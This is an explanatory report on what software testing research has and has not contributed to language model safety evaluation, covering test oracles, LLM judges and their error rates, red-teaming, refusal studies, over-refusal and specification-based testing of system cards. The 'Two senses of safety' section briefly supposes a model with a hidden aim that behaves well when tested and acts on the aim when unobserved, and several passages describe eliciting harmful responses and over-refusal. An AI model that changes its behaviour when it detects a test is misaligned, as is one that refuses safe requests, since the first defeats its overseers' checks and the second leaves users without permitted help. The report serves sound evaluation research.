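# What classical software testing research has and has not contributed to language model safety

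## What software testing and language model safety evaluation each do

Software testing is the practice of running a program on chosen inputs and checking whether it behaves as it should. Researchers have studied it for about fifty years and have developed many techniques and a theory of what tests can establish. Language model safety evaluation is much younger. Evaluators examine large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to find out whether they help people do harm or behave in other ways their developers do not want. Both groups give software inputs, examine the outputs, and draw conclusions about behaviour they have not observed. The two groups have worked mostly separately, and ideas from software testing have reached safety evaluation unevenly.

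Safety evaluation examines language models, but a separate body of work uses them to test ordinary programs. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025), a research roadmap, classifies 26 articles on just one part of that work, the problem of deciding whether a program's output is right.

### Test cases, faults and failures

The *SWEBOK Guide V4.0* (2024), the IEEE Computer Society's reference guide to software engineering, defines testing as running a system on a finite set of test cases, selected from a usually infinite number of possible executions, and checking that it behaves as expected. The system under test can range from a single application to a network of services. A test case specifies everything needed for one run, including the input, the conditions and the expected outcome.

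A test case for a program that sorts whole numbers into ascending order might have the input 3, 1, 2 and the expected output 1, 2, 3. The tester runs the program, compares its output with the expected output, and records a pass or a fail. A test needs some way to judge the output, but this doesn't have to be a stored answer. The tester can also check that no number in the output is smaller than the one before it and that the output contains exactly the same numbers as the input, which works for any list. Researchers often use the term "test case" without defining it formally. *A Structured Approach to Test Case Definition with an Exemplary Illustration* (2025) found a formal definition in only 38 of the 267 software testing papers it reviewed.

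Now suppose the programmer has stored the numbers in a structure that silently drops duplicates. The input 3, 1, 2 still passes, but 2, 1, 2 comes back as 1, 2. Dropping duplicates is a fault, which is a defect in the code, and the short list is a failure, which is a wrong result that someone can observe. The fault was present even when the first test passed.

Tracing a failure back to its fault can be hard. The *SWEBOK Guide V4.0* notes that no theoretical criterion settles in general which fault caused a failure, because several different changes to the code might each remove the failure. It therefore suggests speaking of failure-causing inputs instead, which in the example are all the lists with a repeated number. This term suits language models well, since nobody can point to a faulty line in one.

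An apparent error in a program can come from the tester or the specification. Mathur (2006), in the textbook chapter *Basics of Software Testing*, describes a tester who means to check ascending order, asks for descending order by mistake, and concludes from a correct output that the program is broken. Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, in *Dependability and its Threats*, count it as a failure when a system follows its specification but the specification describes the intended function badly. If the specification for a sorting program doesn't say whether to keep duplicates, a tester and a programmer can disagree about whether 1, 2 is the correct output for a list with duplicates, even if both have read the specification correctly.

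### How a language model responds, and how it refuses

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is a setting called the temperature. In a process called sampling, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. If only two tokens were possible, with scores of 2 and 1, the first would have a probability of about 73% at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of drawing the top-scoring token approaches 100%. Each token depends on all the tokens before it, so one different draw near the start can change the rest of the response.

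A language model can therefore give different responses to the same request. In *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software*, software testing researchers Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues (2026) note that this can happen even at a temperature of zero. It makes tests flaky, meaning that they can pass on one run and fail on the next. The researchers conclude that the system under test comprises the model, its prompt and its settings, and that changing any of these creates a new system that may behave differently on the same input.

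Developers train models to refuse some requests. *PsychoSafe* (2026) defines a refusal as a response that declines to comply. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, distinguish full compliance, partial compliance and non-compliance. They classify a response by what it delivers, because a model can say it is refusing and then supply the material anyway. They sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models, from older ones such as Claude Opus 3 to GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models complied 21% of the time, 17% fully and 4% partially. In 2% of cases a safety filter blocked the request, so the system being tested in those cases was a model plus a filter.

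Other researchers define refusal differently. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) includes instructions for an automatic grader that identify a refusal by phrases such as "I'm sorry, I can't do that". A response that opens with those words and then does as asked could count as a refusal under these instructions, but as compliance under Li and colleagues' definition. Such differences make refusal rates from different studies hard to compare. The paper also grades severity on a five-point scale, from a direct answer up to "over-refusal", a failure in which the model refuses even safe neighbouring requests or scolds the user.

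### Benchmarks, red-teaming and pre-release evaluations

A benchmark is a fixed set of inputs with a fixed scoring method, which evaluators run on many models to compare them. In software testing terms, it is a test suite that many systems share. One example is SORRY-Bench, a collection of harmful requests that supplied 132 of the 200 prompts in the refusal study. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators, separates multiple-choice benchmarks from open-ended ones, whose tasks have many correct responses. Evaluators often score open-ended responses against a rubric, a list of grading criteria, and often have another language model do the grading.

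In red-teaming, people or automated agents try to make a system misbehave and change their approach as they learn what works. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts this with benchmarks, whose inputs stay fixed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), red-teaming results depend on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they make and which tools the model can use. The report also warns that a red team's failure to find a risk does not show that the risk is low.

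Software testers have long recognised a similar difference of purpose. The *Software Testing* chapter in an earlier edition of SWEBOK, the engineering guide, explains that a test meant to find defects succeeds when it makes the system fail, while a test meant to show that software meets its requirements succeeds when no failures appear under realistic conditions. Red-teaming is meant to find defects. People tend to read a benchmark score as showing that a model meets its requirements, but most of the prompt set in the refusal study, for example, is balanced across 14 kinds of harm, which does not reflect what users ask.

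In a pre-release evaluation, developers or outside evaluators examine a model before the public can use it, to help decide whether to release it and with what safeguards. They may combine benchmarks, red-teaming and other methods. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades capacity for safety evaluation, lists arrangements for pre-deployment assessment and published red-team results as separate criteria. It lists system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model and its testing, as one place to look for evidence.

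Terminology varies. In a pilot programme called ARIA, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST (2025), combined model testing, red-teaming and field testing. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* describes field testing as watching how a system behaves with human users in realistic scenarios. Safety researchers also say "evals", which can mean any structured assessment of a model but often means only benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

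### A list to sort and a question about medicine

Suppose a user writes to a chatbot, "I took two paracetamol four hours ago and I still have a fever. Can I take more?" A tester would immediately have difficulty using this message as a test case in the way that 3, 1, 2 was used for the sorting program.

Unlike the sorting program, which has one right output, the medical question has many acceptable answers. A good response might give the usual interval between doses and the daily maximum, ask first about liver disease and other medicines that contain the same drug, or send the user to a pharmacist. Two good responses may have almost no sentences in common, while a bad response may differ from a good one only in the maximum dose it gives. A flat refusal would avoid dangerous advice but leave the user without an answer, and evaluators could reasonably disagree about whether that is a failure.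 Evaluators therefore cannot judge responses by comparing them with a stored answer. Testing researchers call the difficulty of finding a better method the oracle problem.

The tester also cannot rely on reading the program. Someone who reads a ten-line sorting routine can see which comparisons it makes, guess that duplicates might cause trouble, and write a test for them. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted in training, with no line that deals with a topic such as paracetamol. Dobslaw and colleagues argue that developers cannot work out the expected behaviour of such a system by reasoning beforehand and have to run it and observe. They give medical chatbots as an example of a complex field where developers often begin with only a vague idea of what to test. Coverage techniques, which measure how much of a program's code the tests have reached, also have nothing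 obvious to measure in a language model.

Testers cannot try every possible input to either a sorting program or a language model. There are about 2 × 10^96 different lists of ten 32-bit integers, and the *SWEBOK Guide V4.0* assumes an endless supply of possible tests. But lists fall into a few kinds, such as the empty list, a list already in order, and a list with repeats. The code handles lists of the same kind alike, so a tester can learn a lot from one or two tests of each kind. Requests in ordinary language are harder to group this way. The user might mention a child, write in Swahili, or ask the question forty messages into a conversation about something else. Dobslaw and colleagues report from earlier research that small changes in wording can reverse a model's response, so a tester cannot assume that a model will respond the same way to two requests with the same meaning.

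*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) states that traditional testing relies on deterministic behaviour and well-defined oracles, and that machine learning violates both assumptions. This is a fair description of the textbook case, but it overstates the break, because the SWEBOK guide already allows for systems that react differently to the same input and for tests with inconclusive results. Testers of language models routinely face these conditions, which were awkward exceptions in testing ordinary software.

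### Two senses of safety

Safety has two meanings in this field. It can mean that a model refuses harmful requests and does not produce harmful material, or that it does not pursue hidden or unwanted aims, for example by deceiving the people who oversee it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the assessment of loss-of-control risk (the risk that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system) under a separate heading from system evaluations.

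The two senses need to be tested differently. If a model explains how to make a weapon, an evaluator can find the failure in the response. But a model with a hidden aim may respond acceptably to every test and act on the aim only when it doesn't detect a test. A sorting program, by contrast, treats a tester's list the same way as a customer's unless someone has written it to do otherwise.

Most of the work by testing researchers concerns harmful requests and harmful output. To illustrate safety as a testing goal, Dobslaw and colleagues break it into two properties: the model must not generate offensive language and must not encourage harmful behaviour. *STELLAR* (2026) presents a tool that automatically searches for inputs that make a language model application fail. Its safety case study tests whether a model can generate unsafe responses and compares the tool with ASTRAL, an earlier automated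 testing tool for language models. Safety in either sense barely figured in the benchmarks that Hudson, Jit and colleagues (2024) surveyed in *A Software Engineering Perspective on Testing Large Language Models*. Of the 76 in one popular collection, 74 tested correctness, one fairness and one robustness. The collection was built around general abilities, so the count is weak evidence of how many safety benchmarks existed elsewhere.

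### Three outcomes for a testing concept

A concept from software testing can relate to language model safety in one of three ways. Safety researchers may adopt the concept, which this report calls a transferred idea. They may arrive at a practice that has the same logic but has not been shown to come from testing research, which the report calls a parallel idea. Or the concept may not fit because it depends on something that language models lack.

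Each label needs its own kind of evidence. Showing a transfer requires evidence of a link, such as citations of the testing literature in the safety work, or authors who have worked in both fields. Shared vocabulary is not enough. The *Singapore Consensus* has sections on specification, validation and verification, and it describes verification much as the SWEBOK guide does, as assessing whether a system works as specified. But these terms are common throughout engineering, so using them as headings does not show that they came from software testing. Authorship is also limited evidence, because when testing researchers build a tool for language models, they have transferred the idea themselves, but safety evaluators may not use it.

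This report calls two practices parallel if they share the same logic, regardless of who had the idea first. Red-teaming and testing for defects are parallel because both count a discovered failure as a success, whether or not red-teamers learned this from software testing.

A testing concept is a misfit only if it depends on an assumption that doesn't hold for language models, or if the technique failed in experiments. A misfit can be partial. For example, checking an output against a single stored answer works for the sorting program and for a multiple-choice benchmark, but not for the question about paracetamol.

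## Test oracles and the problem of judging a response

Software testers call whatever determines whether an output is acceptable, such as a chatbot's answer about paracetamol, a test oracle. An oracle can be a stored answer, a rule, another program or a person. In large safety evaluations it is now often a second language model or a trained classifier, which evaluators call a judge. Testing researchers have studied oracles since the 1970s and described many of the ways they can fail long before evaluators used models as judges.

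### Howden's oracle and Weyuker's "non-testable" programs

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term "test oracle" to William Howden's 1978 paper *Theoretical and Empirical Studies of Program Testing*. In a 1981 text quoted on the software testing website DevelopSense, Howden defined an oracle as an "external mechanism which can be used to check test output for correctness". His examples included tables, hand-calculated values and informal descriptions of requirements. This early definition was therefore broad enough to cover a person or a model comparing a response with a written rubric.

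Testers do not always have a test oracle. Elaine Weyuker's 1982 paper *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* calls a program non-testable if no oracle exists for it, or if using one is too difficult in practice. Some of these programs compute an answer that nobody knows, and were usually written to find it. Others produce more output than anyone can check.

Safety evaluators mostly struggle with having more output than they can judge. A pharmacist can read one answer about paracetamol and say whether the dose is right, but few evaluators can pay pharmacists to read 10,000 answers. Barr and colleagues call this the human oracle cost problem. Evaluators also struggle when nobody knows whether an answer is correct, as when a model gives instructions for something dangerous and nobody can safely test whether they would work.

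Weyuker's term "non-testable" was still in use 36 years later, in Patel and Hierons's *A mapping study on testing non-testable systems* (2018). Foundational work on testing theory had largely overlooked oracles, so Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011) added them to the formal theory in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*. Of the 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 that Barr and colleagues collected, only 56 dealt with what to do when no automated oracle is available.

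### Kinds of oracle

Barr and colleagues sort oracles by where their information comes from. The table applies their categories to the sorting program and the question about paracetamol.

| Kind of oracle | What it relies on | Sorting program | Question about paracetamol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specified | A formal statement of correct behaviour | Check that the output is in order and has the same numbers as the input | A dosing rule could cover part of the answer |
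| Derived | Documents, past runs or other versions of the system | Compare the output with the last release's | Compare the response with the previous model's |
| Pseudo-oracle, a type of derived oracle | An independently written program for the same task | Compare the output with a second sorting program's | Compare the response with another model's |
| Implicit | Signs of failure in almost any program | Look for a crash | Look for an empty or garbled response |
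| Human | A person's judgement | Read the list | Ask a pharmacist |

The pseudo-oracle, which the survey credits to Davis and Weyuker, works well for sorting because two correct programs return the same list. If the lists differ, at least one program is wrong. Good answers about paracetamol vary, so a tester who compares two of them needs another oracle to decide whether a difference matters. Verdicts are easier to compare than responses because two judges that each answer "safe" or "unsafe" can only agree or disagree.

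An oracle can miss a failure by accepting incorrect behavior, or raise a false alarm by rejecting correct behavior. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if it never misses a failure and complete if it never raises a false alarm. In *Test Oracle Automation in the era of LLMs*, Molina and Gorla (2024) consider false alarms the more serious error in ordinary testing, because programmers waste time debugging code that works. Evaluators deciding whether to release a model may well take the opposite view, because a missed failure can reach the public.

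The survey also allows for probabilistic oracles, which give a probability that an output is acceptable instead of a yes or no. Such an oracle has to do better than a coin flip by a clear margin. If it does so on a given output, a tester can query it repeatedly about that output and become as confident in the verdict as they like. But if the oracle tends to be wrong about that output, repeated queries make the tester more confident in a wrong verdict.

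### How language models became judges

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that early safety evaluations relied on fixed datasets and classifiers that detected toxic language. RealToxicityPrompts (2020) is a well-known example. Toxicity is a poor guide to whether a politely worded response gives dangerous help. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues showed that GPT-4 could rate the general quality of chatbot responses much as people did, and evaluators began using language models to judge safety too. Some judges are general models given instructions, while others, such as Llama Guard, are trained specifically to label content as safe or unsafe. HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests published in 2024, came with its own trained judge.

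A judge costs less than the human oracle it replaces. Testing researchers had already tried something similar. Barr and colleagues list neural networks and other classifiers that learned a program's expected behaviour and then served as oracles. Developers usually validate a safety judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels on a fixed set of responses, and have generally reported high agreement. But evaluators use the judge on responses from other models, often while someone is trying hard to make those models misbehave.

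### How accurate the judges are

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich, the Mila institute and the Université de Montréal tested judges under these harder conditions in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They drew 100 requests at random from HarmBench and sent them to four open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters, using five methods of eliciting harmful responses, one of which sends the request unchanged. An automatic judge called StrongREJECT scored the responses, and people labelled only responses it had flagged as harmful.

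The labellers used a five-point scale, from outright refusal to full compliance, and counted everything from partial compliance upwards as harmful. They did not consider whether harmful instructions would work. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and used a labelling company for another 4,272. The total is 6,642, which matches the abstract, so the 6,442 that appears once in the introduction must be an error. Of these responses, 1,437 (22%) were labelled harmful and 5,205 (78%) harmless, although the paper swaps the two percentages. By the human labels, most of the flagged responses in the sample were false alarms.

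The researchers next compared the human labels with the verdicts of four other judges: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3. For the main comparison they balanced the sample so that half of the 2,746 responses were harmful, which means that guessing would score 50%. Average accuracy across the full set of requests was 57% or 53%, depending on which part of the paper one reads. Three kinds of change affected the result:

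- **The method of eliciting responses.** For one model, the researchers measured how often JailJudge gave a harmful response a higher score than a harmless one. Depending on the method, the figure ranged from 48% to 64%, where guessing would give 50%. Moving the judge's cut-off between safe and unsafe therefore could not fix the problem.
- **The model that wrote the response.** When the researchers sent requests unchanged, the HarmBench judge was right about 45% of responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Responses from smaller models were slightly harder to judge overall.
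- **The subject of the request.** Accuracy differed between categories of harm and between individual requests. When the researchers kept only the 41 requests that the judges handled best, average accuracy rose to 70%.

These figures cover only responses that StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful, so they do not show that judges are wrong about half of all responses. The filter removed most plain refusals, which a judge should find easy, and StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged every harmless response that remained. The filter also removed every harmful response that StrongREJECT missed, so the study measures false alarms better than misses. The judges were not especially strong. The HarmBench classifier, for example, is built on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and current frontier models might do better.

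Judges did better in a gentler experiment at the research organisation RAND. For *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) rewrote responses to requests from HarmBench and other benchmarks. Some rewrites changed the wording, length or layout but kept the meaning, and others reversed the correct verdict. The four judges, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were fairly robust on HarmBench but less so when grading student essays from 1 to 6. The researchers also edited records of AI agents at work to contain violations. Three judges caught 14 of the 16 violations and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11, but with a sample this small the difference is only suggestive. The HarmBench test used just ten original responses, none of them produced under attack, so the two studies are compatible. Together they suggest that an accuracy figure for a judge applies only to the sort of responses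 on which it was measured.

### Correcting a failure rate for the judge's errors

Even an accurate judge can give a misleading failure rate when failures are rare. Suppose a model gives 10,000 responses, of which 1%, or 100, are unsafe. A judge that catches 90% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones will flag 90 unsafe responses and 495 safe ones, or 585 in all. Only about 15% of the flagged responses are unsafe, and an evaluator who trusts the judge will report a failure rate of 5.85%, almost six times the true rate.

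The share of flags that are correct depends on the model as well as the judge. If 20% of the responses were unsafe, the same judge would flag 1,800 unsafe responses and 400 safe ones, and 82% of its flags would be correct.

An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can work back to the true failure rate. Let p be the true rate and q the share of responses that the judge flags. TPR, the true-positive rate, is the share of unsafe responses that the judge flags, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of safe responses that it flags. The flagged responses are the unsafe ones it catches plus the safe ones it gets wrong:

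q = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

Collecting the terms in p gives q = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p, and therefore:

p = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example, this gives (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.01, the true rate of 1%. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The formula works only if TPR and FPR differ, because a judge that flags safe and unsafe responses equally often provides no information.

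The correction is very sensitive to errors in the false-positive rate when failures are rare. If the evaluator assumes a false-positive rate of 4% when it is really 5%, the formula gives a failure rate of 2.2%, more than double the true rate of 1%. If the evaluator assumes 6%, the result is slightly below zero. An estimate of the false-positive rate from 1,000 human-labeled safe responses will typically be off by about 0.7 percentage points, nearly as large as the failure rate itself.

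*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, multiplying the reported rate by the share of flags that are correct. In the example this gives 0.9% instead of 1%, because it removes the false alarms but does not add the ten unsafe responses that the judge missed. Even this correction changed the results a good deal. In one comparison, the method with the highest reported success at eliciting harmful responses had the lowest after correction.

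Part of the reason is that evaluators often collect many responses to a request and count the model as failing if the judge flags any of them. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of safe responses and its errors are independent, it has a 92% chance of flagging at least one of 50 safe responses. A method that produces more responses can therefore look more successful without eliciting anything harmful. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first.

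### From a corrected rate to a statistical test

Evaluators often need to decide whether a model's failure rate is below some acceptable limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a statistical test for this that uses a small set of human-labelled responses and a much larger set labelled only by a judge. The test assumes that the model's true failure rate is at or above the limit, and certifies the model only if the judge's labels provide strong evidence against that assumption.

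The first step is to convert the limit into the rate at which the judge would flag responses. If the limit is α, a model exactly at the limit would produce a flagged rate of:

α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α

With the judge from the earlier example and a limit of 2%, α′ is 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.02, or 6.7%. A model with a flagged rate below 6.7% is probably under the limit, but chance could also have produced a low figure. The test therefore requires a flagged rate below a stricter threshold:

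c = α′ − 1.645 × √[ α′(1 − α′)/n + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀ ]

Here n is the number of responses with judge labels, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of unsafe and safe responses in the human-labelled set. The factor 1.645 keeps the risk of certifying an unsafe model to about 5%, an approximation that improves as the samples grow. The three terms under the square root account for chance variation in the large set, uncertainty about the judge's true-positive rate, and uncertainty about its false-positive rate. With fewer human labels, the last two terms grow and the test becomes harder to pass, which keeps it valid despite an imperfect judge.

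Suppose the evaluator has 10,000 responses with judge labels and 1,000 with human labels, of which 10 are unsafe and 990 safe, and that the estimated error rates are exactly right. The threshold is then 5.5%. The judge flagged 5.85% of responses, so the model is not certified even though its true failure rate is half the limit. If the evaluator knew the judge's error rates for certain, the last two terms would disappear, the threshold would be 6.3%, and the model would pass.

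Feng and colleagues call this loss the "oracle gap". They use "oracle" in the statistical sense of an imaginary evaluator who knows the judge's true error rates, not in the software testing sense of whatever decides if an output is acceptable. The gap makes safe models fail the test more often. Evaluators can narrow it by collecting more human labels.

In this example the evaluator would do better to ignore the judge. If the true failure rate were 2%, the chance of finding ten or fewer unsafe responses among 1,000 would be only about 1%, so the human labels alone are enough to certify the model. Feng and colleagues prove that, with large samples, adding the judge makes the test more powerful only if:

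(TPR − FPR)² > [ α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/p + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/(1 − p) ] / [ p(1 − p) ]

The left side is 0.72 for this judge, and the right side is about 5.0. If the limit were 25% and the true failure rate 20%, the right side would fall to 0.38 and the judge would help. So a judge that helps measure common failures can be useless for showing that a rare failure is rare enough, which is often what a safety evaluator wants to know. Feng and colleagues also warn that their test's approximations are less precise when failures are rare.

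They tried the test on two collections of offensive comments and a dataset of safe and unsafe chatbot responses. It kept wrongful certification to about 5% and, when the judge was good, did better than using human labels alone. Prediction-powered inference, an existing method that uses the judge's labels without modelling its two error rates separately, usually detected safe models more often. It still fell short of the imaginary evaluator. Shen and colleagues try to get more from a small human-labelled set by limiting the judge's error rates to a plausible range. This reduced the mean squared error of the estimated failure rate by up to about 9% compared with other methods, and by up to about 30% when they also grouped responses by the judge's confidence.

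All these calculations assume that the judge makes errors at the same rates in the human-labelled set and the larger set. *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives good reason to doubt this whenever the two sets come from different models or elicitation methods. An evaluator who moves to a new model therefore needs new human labels, which reduces the savings from using a judge.

### Whether several judges are better than one

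An evaluator might hope to cancel out judges' errors by taking a majority vote. If three judges are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97% of the time. Engineers had the same hope for N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs for the same task and the system uses the output that most of the programs agree on.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from a single specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million test cases. Six versions never failed, and the rest succeeded more than 99% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the test cases, far more often than independent errors would produce. Some programmers had made similar mistakes without contact with each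 other.

Judges have the same problem, and it appears to be worse. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) measured the correlation between errors when one judge votes several times, where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means the votes are always right or wrong together. On a benchmark that asks which of two responses follows an instruction better, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for judges from the Qwen3 family and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. One small Qwen3 judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five. Under the paper's fitted statistical model, three votes with a correlation of 0.7 would raise a 90% accurate judge only to 90.4%, instead of the 97% expected if the errors were independent.

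Asking a probabilistic oracle again does not help here, because the judge's errors on a particular response are mostly consistent and only a small part is random. Mixing judges from different families did not make the errors independent either. Yang and colleagues studied general quality judgements, but the safety results are similar. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, three of the four judges were between 51% and 59% accurate overall. On responses that all the other judges got wrong, their accuracy dropped to between 17% and 30%. If the errors had been independent, it would have stayed about the same. For some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still mostly wrong.

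Yang and colleagues also let pairs of judges debate. The smallest Qwen3 judge gained about 30 percentage points when its partner was much stronger, while pairs of similar judges gained at most 5 points. The weaker judge may simply have adopted the stronger one's verdict, in which case an evaluator could use the stronger judge alone. Part of the gain could also be an artefact, because the software substituted a default when it failed to read a verdict and kept no record of doing so.

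Disagreement between judges is still useful, as it is with pseudo-oracles, because it shows that at least one verdict is wrong and that a person should look at the response. But judges can disagree because they apply different standards. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala et al., 2026), a study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, gave six judges the same responses and measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. For requests about violence and other overt harms in English, agreement on whether a response was safe was 0.60. For automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, it was −0.04, although the judges' labels matched 74% of the time, mainly because most judges called nearly everything safe.

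Claude Haiku 4.5 was the exception, calling most of the responses in regulated fields unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice. A vote would overrule it without settling whether it was right. The study had no human labels to show which judges were correct, and people could reasonably disagree too. Statistical corrections don't help here because they treat human labels as correct.

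### What came from testing research

Testing researchers named the oracle problem and analyzed it carefully. They separated producing test inputs from judging whether the outputs are right, and they distinguished oracles that miss failures from oracles that raise false alarms. Knight and Leveson showed, decades before researchers used juries of language models, that separately produced systems can fail on the same inputs.

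There is little sign that safety researchers built their judges on this work, so the use of judges as oracles is best described as a parallel idea. *A Coin Flip for Safety* traces judges to toxicity classifiers and chatbot ratings, and cites none of the classic papers on test oracles. Yang and colleagues explain correlated votes through the mathematics of juries, which goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher Condorcet, and do not discuss N-version programming.

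The methods for dealing with a judge's errors came from outside software testing. Barr and colleagues define soundness and completeness by comparison with a perfect oracle, which they say nobody can have except in trivial cases. Their definitions describe the kinds of error an oracle can make, but not how many errors to expect, which an evaluator with 585 flagged responses needs to know. The formula for calculating this came from epidemiology, and the tests built on it came from statistics and machine learning.

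## Written specifications as the standard of correct behaviour

Two judges can disagree about whether the same financial advice is safe because they apply different standards. Software testers settle such disputes by consulting a specification, which states how the system should behave. Language model developers publish two kinds of document that might serve as specifications, and researchers have tested models against both. System cards mostly report how a model behaved in testing, while behaviour documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, set out how models should behave.

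### Tracing tests to requirements

In specification-based testing, a tester derives tests from the specification instead of from the program's code. The tester splits the specification into separate requirements, writes tests for each, and records which tests belong to which requirement. Testers call this record-keeping traceability. For the sorting program, the record might look like this:

| Requirement | Test inputs |
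|---|---|
| The output is in ascending order | 3, 1, 2 |
| The output keeps repeated numbers | 2, 1, 2 |
| An empty list gives an empty list | None |

Even if both tests pass, the table shows that nobody has tested the empty list. If the test with the list 2, 1, 2 fails, the table also shows which requirement the program breaks. But a filled row means only that a test exists, and sorting one short list correctly is weak evidence that the program can sort long ones.

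Benchmarks such as SORRY-Bench group their requests by kind of harm. Suppose a developer states that its model directs people in crisis to a helpline. If a benchmark's self-harm category contains only requests for methods, and the benchmark checks only for refusals, it does not test that statement, however many requests it has. The list of categories does not reveal the gap, because self-harm is already on it.

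### From a system card to a set of tests

*Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) treats the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as specifications. Its method, LEST, openly applies ideas from research into software requirements and testing to language models, although software researchers made this transfer themselves.

LEST first picks out the parts of each card that deal with mental health and self-harm, violent and other harmful content, or fairness and bias, and extracts 178 candidate statements from them. Three researchers read all the statements and decided by majority vote that 56 were safety claims about the model. For each claim, they then asked whether a prompt could produce evidence about it, whether any of 97 requests from SORRY-Bench did so, and whether a refusal was the right thing to look for. Looking for a refusal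 suits a claim that the model refuses violent requests, but not a claim that its advice is accurate.

| Step | Claims remaining |
|---|---|
| Safety claims found in the two system cards | 56 |
| Testable by prompting the model | 29 |
| Exercised by at least one benchmark request | 17 |
| Suited to a check for refusal | 9 |
| Contradicted by a confirmed failure | 6 |

Outsiders cannot test the other 27 claims by prompting. Eighteen of them describe something inside the model, or an evaluation that outsiders cannot repeat. Six describe one component in isolation, such as a safety filter, and a user who receives a refusal cannot tell which component produced it. No response to a prompt could objectively support or contradict the last three. The companies' own staff could presumably check many of the 27. A larger share of the claims was untestable by outsiders for GPT-5.5 (16 of 25) than for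 Claude Opus 4.8 (11 of 31).

Another 12 testable claims dropped out at the next step because the benchmark's requests covered the same broad subjects but did not test the claims themselves. Eight more had suitable requests but needed someone to assess the content of the response, which LEST does not attempt. In the end, LEST could look for contradictions to only 9 of the 56 claims.

### How 312 apparent failures became 19

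Claude Opus 4.8 refused 94 of the 97 original requests, and GPT-5.5 refused 93. LEST tested whether the models would still refuse when the wording changed. It replaced words with near-synonyms, added or removed adjectives, paraphrased whole requests, or substituted one social group for another. The paper calls this mutation, although it changes the request rather than the model. LEST sent 1,836 variants to both models and looked for cases where a model had refused the original request but complied with a variant.

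Three automated judges voted on each response and flagged 312 such cases. The researchers then read them all and confirmed 19, or 6%. In 159 cases the new wording had removed the harmful intent, so the model did nothing wrong by answering. In 94 others the request was still harmful, or might have been, but the researchers decided the model had not really complied. The remaining 40 were unclear, or the researchers did not reach a majority on them.

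The rewording was much more reliable than these figures suggest. In a separate sample of 150 varied requests, 134 (89%) kept their harmful intent, compared with 88 (28%) of the 312 flagged ones. Models that refuse nearly all harmful requests will still answer most harmless ones, so the few requests that lost their harmful intent are concentrated among the apparent failures. Correcting for a judge's error rates would not solve this, because a judge can be right that a model complied when the request was no longer harmful.

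The 19 confirmed failures are about 0.6% of the 3,417 responses to variants of requests that a model had refused. The true number could be higher, since nobody read the responses that the judges did not flag.

### What the confirmed failures contradict

The paper reports that six of nine claims were contradicted, and five of those six concern Claude Opus 4.8. Its breakdown by subject shows that four of the five are about mental health and self-harm, where the researchers confirmed only one failure, so all four rest on the same response. The fifth, about fairness, also rests on a single response. One failure is enough to refute a claim that a model always refuses, but readers could easily mistake five contradicted claims for five separate failures.

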